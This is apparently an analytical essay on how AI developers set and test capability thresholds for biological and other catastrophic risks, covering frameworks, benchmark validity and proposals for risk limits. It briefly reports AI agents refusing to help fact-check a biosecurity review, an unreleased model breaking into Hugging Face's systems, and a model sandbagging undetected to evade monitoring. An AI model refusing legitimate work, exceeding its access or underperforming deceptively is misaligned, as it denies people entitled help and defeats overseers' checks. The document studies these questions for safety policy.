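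Seven outside experts also tried the agent for three to five hours each. They saw the largest benefit for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced person by months. This is evidence that the agent helps people somewhat more experienced than the novices in OpenAI's threshold.

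OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together move a model past the threshold. This directly addresses risk creep, and OpenAI can do it because its baseline is fixed at 2021. OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking as High, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence.

Barak defended the decision in remarks reported by Fortune (2025), saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the classification as an example for other developers. With this classification, OpenAI was for the first time claiming that a system was safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities, according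 to the outside analysis *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*.

### What precaution leaves open

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but the tests showed that the danger was plausible, and they thought that was enough for a harm this severe.

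That seems right as a judgement about the safeguards. If an outcome could kill very large numbers of people, a modest chance of it can justify moderately burdensome safeguards. But the same reasoning would have justified ASL-3 even if the threshold had been in the wrong place. A company that feared biological weapons but tested an irrelevant skill would eventually have found its models passing the test. Because it couldn't then rule out the danger, it would have added safeguards for the same good reason.

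Precaution also fails when a company has tested the wrong bottleneck and believes it has ruled out the danger, because precaution only helps once a test has raised an alarm that nobody can dismiss. Anthropic tried to guard against this by requiring, in its policy, a compelling case that no substantial threat had gone unexamined. Whether a company can make that case depends on how well it understands what stops attackers, which it can't learn by being cautious about test scores.

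Acting early in 2025 also required relatively little sacrifice. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only moderate computing costs and intended them to affect a narrow range of requests. Neither company had to withhold its model from the public. Their decisions are good evidence that they would accept some burden to avoid a severe but unproven harm, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if the same doubt called for a long delay, as it might at a higher threshold such as CB-2.

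## The case that thresholds follow what can be tested

Under OpenAI's own rules, a danger has to be testable before it gets a threshold. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* reserves thresholds for "Tracked Categories", the areas of capability that OpenAI measures before each major release and prepares safeguards for. A capability has to meet five conditions to qualify:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
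- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: there is a plausible way for the capability to cause harm that meets OpenAI's definition of severe.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with older tools such as those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

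Severity and measurability therefore count equally, and a danger can be left off the list for lacking either. A danger that met every condition except measurability could become a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. In its announcement of the new framework, OpenAI described the tracked areas as those with "mature evaluations". It drew the conditions partly from Meta's framework, so it is probably not the only company that thinks this way.

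The five conditions still applied when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relied on the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had promised to rewrite the framework, but the changes it had announced by then concerned safeguards during training and release, and it did not mention the conditions.

### Dangers without a good test

OpenAI's Research Categories are long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI says some of these need more work "before they can be rigorously measured". Others do no direct harm but could weaken its safeguards. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication were part of a tracked category called Model Autonomy until OpenAI split it up in 2025. OpenAI kept tracking AI self-improvement but moved these two to the Research Categories because it considered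 its threat models for them too immature.

Nuclear weapons are the sceptics' best example because the harm would undoubtedly be severe. OpenAI removed them from the tracked list in the same revision. One reason it gave was that nobody can fully study their development without classified information. It also said that physical barriers, such as restricted materials and equipment, make an attack less likely whatever a model can explain. OpenAI did not say whether the testing problem or the lower risk mattered more.

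A year later the law required OpenAI to cover more dangers, but its thresholds hardly changed. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes nuclear and radiological weapons in one of its risk categories, yet the top two tiers of that category mention only biological and chemical threats. The document also covers harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI lists no tiers, and loss of control, for which it calls all the tiers exploratory except those for self-improvement. OpenAI argues that it can deal with manipulation better by monitoring how people use its models than by testing the models before release. This may well be right, but it means that a danger can be on the company's official list for legal reasons and still have no capability threshold.

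The gap may have mattered in the summer of 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI already tracked hacking ability, but its framework put a model's ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, and its tendency to work around safeguards, under two of the Research Categories. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". A threshold for autonomy might not have prevented the breach, but the breach makes it harder to defend OpenAI's decision to put off setting one until the science matured.

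OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is evidence against the view that thresholds follow what can be tested. Persuasion is fairly easy to test, since researchers can show people an argument written by a model and ask whether it changed their minds. OpenAI nevertheless dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it said the harms did not fit its definition of severe.

The second condition is also stricter than "easy to test". The tested capability has to track the potential for severe harm closely, so an easily run quiz with no connection to weapons would not satisfy it. OpenAI tracks biology, so by its own account it has tests that meet this condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests, which gives outsiders little help in checking.

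### What the biological tests consisted of

Ho and Berg examined those details in a June 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, which covered the biological tests at eight labs. Question sets with fixed answers that a computer could grade made up about 40% of the biological tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. These percentages are based on small numbers of tests and describe only that spring's reports. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for its o3 and o4-mini models, so one more test could have changed OpenAI's share by about ten points.

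Meta had also published some biological testing, though less than the other three. Ho and Berg found no public information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any.

Three question sets appeared most often.

| Question set | What it asks about | Why its makers built it | State in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Problems that come up in difficult virology work, often shown in images | To test practical knowledge that is hard to find online | Models had passed the expert average but still had room to improve |
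| LAB-Bench | General research tasks, such as planning experiments and reading figures | To see whether AI could be a useful assistant to biologists | Largely saturated |
| WMDP (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) | Hazardous knowledge, including in biology and chemistry | To help researchers make models "unlearn" such knowledge | Largely saturated |

Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the other two. Its questions cover what goes wrong in practice, and many draw on tacit knowledge. They are also hard enough that the experts averaged less than a quarter correct, even with internet access and questions in their own specialties.

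LAB-Bench covers biology in general and relies on published information. One part tests whether the model can find artificial errors inserted into public laboratory instructions. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real mistakes, and they note that an attacker could look up the correct version. The WMDP questions mostly reminded them of a science quiz. A quiz suited the makers' purpose, because researchers who want to remove knowledge from a model need a quick way to check whether it is gone. The labs then used the same questions for a different purpose, to help judge whether a model was dangerous.

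This pattern supports the sceptics. If labs had designed tests to match their thresholds, we would expect them to use fewer tests that other people had built for other purposes. They seem instead to have used what was available. Anthropic is a partial exception, because it also ran the planning trial and had experts question its model.

Outsiders cannot tell what the results of the less standard tests mean. In Anthropic's planning trial, the cutoff for a significant added risk was five times the control group's score. Ho and Berg point out that the control group scored 25%, which puts the cutoff at 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, no model could have reached it, however dangerous the model was. The cutoff would make sense if Anthropic had expected the control group to score 20% or less, or if the scale went above 100%, but the company did not publish the range of scores or the marking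 scheme. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed marking scheme could help an attacker, but it is hard to see how disclosing the maximum score could.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against a standard for reporting such tests. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. None of the three gave an example question, fully described how testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions.

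Google's report also left out how well human experts did on the same questions. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest. One comparison favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Still, readers needed the expert scores most, because a developer can hardly use a test to show that a model is harmless if the model matches experts on it.

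### Saturation in 2026

By August 2026 many biology questions were no longer useful for comparing models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, studied the problem in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* using item response theory. This statistical method estimates each question's difficulty and how well it separates stronger from weaker test-takers.

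In the simplest version of the method, a question that a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly gives *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about the model's ability. A question that the model gets right half the time gives 0.25, while one that it gets right 99% of the time gives about 0.01, so it would take roughly 25 of the easier questions to learn as much as from one of the harder ones. A saturated test can therefore have hundreds of questions and still give very little information about the model's ability.

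Ellison and colleagues found that a harder group of tasks still distinguished between the models. This is more encouraging for question sets than what Ho and Berg reported a year earlier, because it suggests that labs can keep the method if they keep replacing the questions. It also makes the scores more worrying, because recent gains were concentrated in these harder tasks, which Ellison and colleagues describe as theoretically relevant to real-world risks.

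OpenAI's card for Astra shows the same turnover in tests of safeguards. OpenAI retired two tests of whether outsiders can slip instructions to a model, because recent models had saturated them. Astra scored 99.99% on a related test. OpenAI had also introduced harder tests of how models handle sensitive requests, built from difficult real conversations, after the standard ones became relatively saturated. These tests of behaviour are easier to replace than tests of dangerous knowledge, because OpenAI can collect new examples from its users. Writers of biology tests can't collect new examples of attacks this way, so they have to rely on experts' guesses about what an attacker would find difficult.

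### When a reliable test measures the wrong thing

The sceptics' deeper objection would remain even if every question were new and difficult. In the study of measurement, a test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Bathroom scales that always read five kilos too high are reliable. They correctly show whether someone has gained weight, but they can't be trusted to show whether that person is under a weight limit.

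Labs' tests have a similar problem, because the most precise ones are not the most valid. If a model answered 80% of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions correctly, the margin of error from the choice of questions would be about 2.2 percentage points. Anthropic's planning trial, with its small groups, had a margin of 13 points. A company that wanted only clear, repeatable numbers would prefer WMDP, although the trial was much closer to the help that Anthropic's threshold described.

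*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applied this way of thinking to the first version of Anthropic's policy. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so Anthropic assigned each model to a safety level using evidence such as test scores and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The policy was therefore valid only if the levels reflected the risk.

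Kasirzadeh gave several reasons to doubt that the thresholds track severe harm. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths, but did not justify the number. It also counted only harm that a model caused directly, which left out slower effects such as an arms race between countries. And it assessed models one at a time, although an attacker might combine several models that were each below the threshold. This last point supports the sceptics' case particularly well, because testing one model is easier than testing combinations.

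Some of this is out of date, since Anthropic's policy no longer relies on a casualty figure. But Kasirzadeh also recommended a larger safety buffer between a model's test results and the higher safety levels, to compensate for weak tests. Anthropic instead dropped its fixed buffer the following month.

The main threat to the validity of biology tests is that most cover only part of the path to an attack. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the studies available at the time and found that most measured access to information, usually an early stage. They found no study linking better access to information with success at the later stages, where an attacker needs materials, skills and a laboratory. In the four-stage example from the first section, the studies covered stage 1 and provided no figures for stage 3.

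Better experimental design did not extend these tests beyond planning. An early study asked students with no scientific training to plan an attack with a model's help, but it had no control group. RAND then ran a trial with 45 people and OpenAI ran one with 100, and both compared participants who had a model with participants who had only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model. Participants were still writing plans or answering questions, so even a perfect trial of this kind would not measure how much a model helps with the rest of the project.

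Peppin and colleagues, some of whom worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion was slightly too strong, because a trial with a few dozen people can easily miss a real effect, and the models they reviewed, from GPT-4's generation, are far behind those of 2026. They also recommended that researchers study the whole chain from intention to attack and ask where a model would change the outcome, and that advice has held up better.

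Two trials published in February 2026 moved the evidence from theory towards experiment, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026). But the gap between test results and real-world risk was still large enough that summer for Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years of work in and around biodefence, to review hundreds of papers on it. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner examines what biosecurity tests measure and how far the results are from an estimate of that risk. He admires the researchers and wants to know how to connect their scores to the danger.

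When Turner asked AI agents to check the facts in a draft of the review, nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner ended up checking the paper by hand. One researcher's lost time matters little if the safeguards prevent an attack, but a threshold that reacts to the wrong skill would waste legitimate scientists' time in the same way without making anyone safer.

### Why labs still use question sets

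Defenders of question sets have a good practical argument. Ho and Berg criticize these tests but also call them the only ones whose results are easy to compare numerically between labs and over time. For example, they judged OpenAI's o4-mini about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4, but nobody knows how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. With a public question set, another lab or an outside group can run the same test and compare the results.

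The comparison works only if everyone runs the test the same way, and in 2025 they did not. OpenAI gave o3 the Virology Capabilities Test in a format with one correct choice per question. The model scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so it seemed to have made no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used a harder format in which a model had to pick every correct choice. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

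Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated. They note that SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report had come out, so this was hardly OpenAI's fault. But a company that relied on the first result to decide whether o3 needed a closer look could have missed a real improvement. The example also helps the defenders, because the problem was discovered only when someone else could rerun the test, and an error in a private trial might have gone unnoticed.

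Cost is the other part of the answer. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them. Ho and Berg suggest running hands-on laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, rather than for every release. This seems sensible, provided that a company doesn't treat a reassuring trial of an old model as evidence about a much stronger new one.

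Hands-on trials can also be invalid, because they may overstate the danger if the organisers choose too simple a task, or understate it if participants have less time and determination than a terrorist group would. So a lab that replaced all its question sets with trials would have more relevant evidence, but would still have to guess how well the results applied to the real world.

Defenders can also argue that easy tests are useful for ruling out danger, but there is new reason to worry about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without detection when pushed to evade monitoring. Astra was acting under instruction, and OpenAI found it less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety rules. Even so, it is becoming harder to trust a low score as evidence that a model isn't dangerous.

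It is therefore doubtful that the biological tests of 2025 met OpenAI's own standard of closely tracking the potential for severe harm. OpenAI was right to track biology anyway, but it did not make the same exception for nuclear weapons. Severity cannot explain the difference, because either kind of weapon could kill millions of people. OpenAI may have judged nuclear harm less likely because the physical barriers are higher, or it may have tracked biology because only biology had question sets ready to run. But a company may be able to measure with a government's help what it cannot measure alone. In 2025, Anthropic got around the problem of classified knowledge by relying on a US nuclear security agency for its nuclear tests.

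## The case for limits on risk instead of capability

Defenders and sceptics of the current thresholds disagree about how companies chose them, but both accept that a threshold should describe what a model can do. Supporters of a third view think companies should set limits on risk instead, because the harm from a model also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it, and how well prepared everyone else is. They think a policy should state how much risk is acceptable, and that a company should have to argue that its model stays within that limit.

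Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI worked out what limits on risk would involve in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In one of their examples, a model must not raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The researchers favour such limits but don't think anyone can rely on them alone yet.

### Limits in other industries

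In American aviation, the chance of a failure that stops a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries have a middle band like the one between these two limits, in which operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

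Some limits give severity extra weight. Dutch nuclear rules limit the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 100,000, and of one that kills 1,000 people to 1 in a billion. An accident that is 100 times as deadly therefore has to be 10,000 times less likely.

AI companies could use this method, but they would have trouble finding an existing risk limit to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other regulators, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

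### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues would keep capability thresholds and use risk limits to help set them. Ideally, a regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears the harm. Analysts would then use threat scenarios to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit, and set the threshold there.

A limit on risk would give a meaning to phrases like "significantly help", which the companies' thresholds don't define. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands of people, and analysts expect ten groups a year to make a serious attempt. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 100,000.

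Unfortunately, no trial could check it. Even if every participant failed, researchers would need about 300,000 of them to be 95% confident that the true success rate was below 1 in 100,000. They would have to estimate the rate instead, by combining uncertain guesses about each stage of the project. And if 100 groups tried each year instead of ten, the permitted help would be ten times smaller for the same model.

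The main advantage of a risk limit is that it applies to the harm itself, so a company can't satisfy it by testing an irrelevant skill. A company could also measure biological and cyber risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, and notice if it was tolerating far more of one than the other. Setting the limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. Risk limits needn't be stricter than capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues thought companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm and gave too little weight to how likely that was, which can make thresholds too restrictive.

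They still recommend that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. AI has caused few incidents to learn from, and the risk of rare disasters is hard to estimate in any field. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might attack and how vulnerable society is. A company also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. One partial remedy is to ask separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the final estimate.

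Even the choice of time period matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would suit a company's yearly planning but would not cover harm from a weapons project that took several years.

Under this proposal, a company whose capability threshold appeared to allow too much risk could leave the threshold unchanged if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate. This caution is sensible while the estimates are poor, but a limit with this exception would do little to constrain a determined company.

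### What the frameworks lacked in 2025

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives an idea of how far companies were from stating such limits. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework, before its 2026 changes, scored highest at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

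| Area | Highest score | Median | Score for matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |

None of the twelve companies stated the maximum risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm in deaths and dollars but did not say what probability of it was acceptable. xAI also specified a level of harm, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but gave no probability. None of the companies described how it decided what risk to tolerate.

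The missing probabilities are more solid evidence than the scores because they hardly depend on the scoring. The criteria assume that AI companies should manage risk much as nuclear operators do, so a low score can't show that they should. The researchers also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

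It is less clear why risk limits are missing. The researchers suggest that companies could copy good governance from older industries but mostly haven't. They also suggest that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, even a company that wanted to publish a risk limit would have struggled to justify one.

### Confidence without numbers

Collman, Rogero and Brewer are more critical in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. They wrote it in their own names for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They object that companies treat a model that tests below a threshold as though its capabilities were below that threshold. A test shows the least that a model can do, and later users may get more out of the model.

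They want each company to estimate the chance that it has failed to foresee, detect or protect against a dangerous capability, and then the risk that remains. In the made-up test described earlier, a model that failed the test still had a 1.4% chance of being dangerous. Whether that chance is small enough to ignore depends on how bad the harm would be, but a company using a yes-or-no threshold would record the model as below it and have no reason to consider the question.

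Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic's 2025 policy left out highly persuasive models because the company did not understand the danger well enough, yet the policy required a compelling case that no substantial threat had gone unexamined. They think a company may leave out a danger if it can show that the risk is below some figure, but not because it doesn't understand the danger. The same objection applies to OpenAI's rule that a danger must be measurable before it gets a threshold.

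Any numbers the companies gave might well be wrong. Collman and colleagues consider this partly a reason to publish them, since critics can attack a published guess and the company can improve it. They note that NASA publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't make the numbers a sound basis for decisions. Collman and colleagues expect an honest estimate to show that continued development is reckless, while people who run AI companies presumably expect otherwise. With so little data, both sides could produce figures they sincerely believed.

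They also suspect that companies avoid giving numbers because honest ones would scare off investors and alarm politicians. Companies do have that incentive, but the lack of a reliable method would also explain why they leave the numbers out.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice goes part of the way towards a risk limit. It is voluntary, and the European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, these providers are supposed to compare their risk estimates with criteria set in advance and release a model only when every systemic risk is acceptable. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that they must quantify a safety margin, which allows for gaps in their tests and the chance of someone getting round the safeguards.

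The company decides what level of risk is acceptable. Fixing that level early should stop it from relaxing its standards just before a release, but a company with a high tolerance for risk could still follow the code fully. Because the risk tiers have to describe what models can do, a company can apparently comply without ever stating a probability. The code is therefore more like a capability threshold with added documentation than like the aviation rule, although the safety margin is a real addition.

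### Arguments in place of lists

Until version 3.0 of its policy, on February 24, 2026, Anthropic listed the controls that each AI Safety Level required. It now calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models, and instead describes the argument that a developer should be able to make. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.

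This is a claim about risk, because it concerns how likely harm is once the safeguards are in place. But a capability threshold, which Anthropic has since reworded, still determines when the developer has to make the argument, and "significantly" still has no numerical definition. Anthropic has in effect adopted half of the third view, because it asks for an argument but doesn't state the limit that the argument has to meet.

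Anthropic's Risk Reports go further than its old policy did. In them, the company must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If the comparison with competitors is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules meet some of Collman and colleagues' requests, although the policy does not require a probability.

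GovAI describes another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Separating the assessment from its consequences should make the assessment more honest. But the consequences also became weaker, because Anthropic dropped language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. GovAI's researchers disliked this at first, but came to think that openness was better than a promise the company would probably not have kept. The old promise already had an exception for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards.

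Measurability still influenced the new policy. One threshold covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the others. The company also cites severity, saying that faster AI research could quickly bring on every other danger. Both reasons favor testing for AI research, so we can't tell from this case which one matters more to Anthropic.

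OpenAI has also moved towards safety cases. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after the Hugging Face breach. In September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any such run at the frontier, and that it was working on a framework to formalise the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for each stage: sealed-off environments during research, tests of the model's behaviour and close monitoring when staff use it, and protection against misuse after release. The timing suggests that the breach prompted these changes more than the debate over risk limits did.

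A safety case can include evidence that a threshold leaves out, such as how well the company contains a model during training. But it has to show that the system is safe enough, and someone has to decide what "enough" means. An aircraft maker can argue that it meets a target of one in a billion. OpenAI's standard in the *Preparedness Framework* is that risks are "sufficiently minimized", which is a much less precise target.

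### Earlier warnings

Other proposals keep capability thresholds and add triggers that go off sooner. One from June 2026 addresses an imbalance in the evidence for thresholds like CB-2. A company needs evidence that a model could help a team from start to finish before concluding that the model has reached the threshold, and nobody can ethically test that. But the company can conclude that the model hasn't reached it by pointing to just one missing or doubtful step.

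The proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, each tied to a bottleneck that the model has eased. A company would commit in advance to stronger protections if, for example, people in an uplift trial finished a task faster by a stated margin or needed less correction from experts. In the four-stage example from the first section, a model that made three of the stages certain nearly tripled the whole project's chance of success, to 5%. A warning level could catch that increase even though the company could truthfully report that the project would still almost always fail.

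Companies can reverse this imbalance, though, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025 when they added safeguards because they could not rule out a capability. The new triggers also have to be things a company can measure. This could bring back the sceptics' original problem, because the easiest task to time in a trial might well be one that never held attackers back.

In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) proposes that governments set triggers for AI and biology, each tied to an action agreed beforehand. He gives an example from 2023, when he had to advise whether to alert the president to two infections in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and surveillance data showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised waiting.

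| What to watch for | What it should set off |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise has used AI to overcome experimental problems that used to require expert judgement | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated DNA sequence, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools |
| AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and laboratories that work to order |

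These triggers are based on practical ability and real events, so they are closer to severe harm than a score on written questions is. Panjabi contrasts them with the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and leaders of several large AI companies signed in October 2026. He objects that the accord leaves companies largely free to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

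However, some of the actions he proposes would have to come before their triggers, because a government that waited for the evidence might never see it. Without tracing tools, a DNA supplier may be unable to tell that a sequence came from an AI model. Independent testers are among the people most likely to notice that a model can replace expert judgement.

### Who checks the estimate

The main objection to the third view is that outsiders would find a risk estimate even harder to check than a test result. Another laboratory can rerun a public question set, as SecureBio did with OpenAI's models, but nobody can check a company's guess about how many groups will attempt an attack next year in the same way. Koessler and colleagues accept that regulators might have to produce their own estimates, which would take a lot of effort and expertise.

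A policy that relies on arguments also leaves more to the company's discretion than one that lists controls. When Anthropic's policy listed the controls for a safety level, an auditor could check whether each one was in place. Whether an argument is "strong" is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic's own executives usually have the final say. GovAI concludes that, for now, the company will effectively be "grading its own homework". The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

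Supporters of risk limits can fairly answer that capability thresholds already depend on judgement, because they use words like "meaningful". With a numerical limit, two companies that disagreed about the same trial results would at least have to say which of their assumptions differed, such as how many people would try to cause harm or how often they would succeed.

Using risk limits to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, seems the most workable approach at present. Companies would have to explain how severity affected their choices, but they could still base immediate decisions on capabilities they can test. The approach would also show where they know least. For biological weapons, any risk estimate depends heavily on how much a model helps with the hardest practical steps, which companies can't find out by writing a limit or a safety case.

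## What holds attackers back in biology, and whether tests reach it

Biosecurity researchers disagree about which practical steps are the hardest. Some think attackers mostly lack laboratory skill and an effective team, neither of which a chatbot can supply. Others think much of this supposed skill is unwritten advice that a chatbot can supply quite well. The companies' biological tests in 2025 mostly measured chatbots' written advice, so they came fairly close to the bottleneck if attackers lack good advice, but not if they lack skill.

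### The case for skill and teamwork

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has argued for years that people underestimate the practical side of making biological weapons. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers who had worked in the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says that policymakers tend to think about biological weapons as if they were nuclear ones, which nobody can build without rare and closely guarded material. Biological materials and equipment have many ordinary uses and are much easier to buy, so people conclude, she says, that the weapons are easy to make.

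She concluded from her interviews that the main barrier is expertise in weapons work, which even excellent civilian scientists lack at first. One new Soviet centre hired leading specialists and still spent about five years learning the work, with trainers from an established facility. Veterans of the American programme told her that theirs had needed about two decades.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce a weapon, even though the Russian institute that had designed it supplied detailed written procedures and samples. The factory's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took another three years of experiments.

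She gives several reasons why such gaps are hard to fill. Some skills are personal, and people may not know they have them. Others belong to a team, which loses them when its members separate. Groups that work in secret also tend to organise in ways that make learning harder. A chatbot's instructions are written knowledge, like the factory's, and a beginner may not be able to tell when they are wrong. She also objects that most assessments of new technology cover only the first stage of a weapons project. Later stages, such as production and delivery, need different skills and can ruin the work already done.

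This is strong evidence that instructions alone are not enough, but weaker evidence about what a terrorist group could do with AI. The programmes she studied aimed to make military weapons, and a terrorist group could settle for much less. They also ended decades ago, and nobody in them could question an adviser at any hour. Because a chatbot can answer questions, it is more like the visiting scientists than the written procedures. But the scientists could watch the factory's staff work, while a chatbot mostly depends on what a beginner thinks to tell it.

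One former Soviet scientist told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that terrorists could easily make a biological weapon. She asked him to go through the process stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else they would have to know. By the end he had changed his mind, as did former American scientists. A company whose threat scenario covers only the first stage could likewise underestimate how much attackers need to know. But the exercise is also biased, because someone listing obstacles isn't looking for ways around them.

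### The case that this is false comfort

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that companies should stop relying on attackers' lack of tacit knowledge as a safeguard. They start with a Norwegian terrorist who had no scientific training and taught himself to build a bomb, largely from online sources. He had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly solve problems that his sources had not prepared him for. Brent and McKelvey break such success into elements and argue that a model can describe each of them in words. They then asked three models from 2024 for guidance on a biological test case and judged the answers accurate. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated person, and that companies' safety assessments understate the danger.

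Part of the dispute is about definitions. Turner, reviewing the paper in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), explains that by the paper's definition, knowledge is no longer tacit once a model puts it into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can make some tacit knowledge explicit, but thinks there is plenty they can't. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether lacking the knowledge nobody can write down is enough to stop an attacker.

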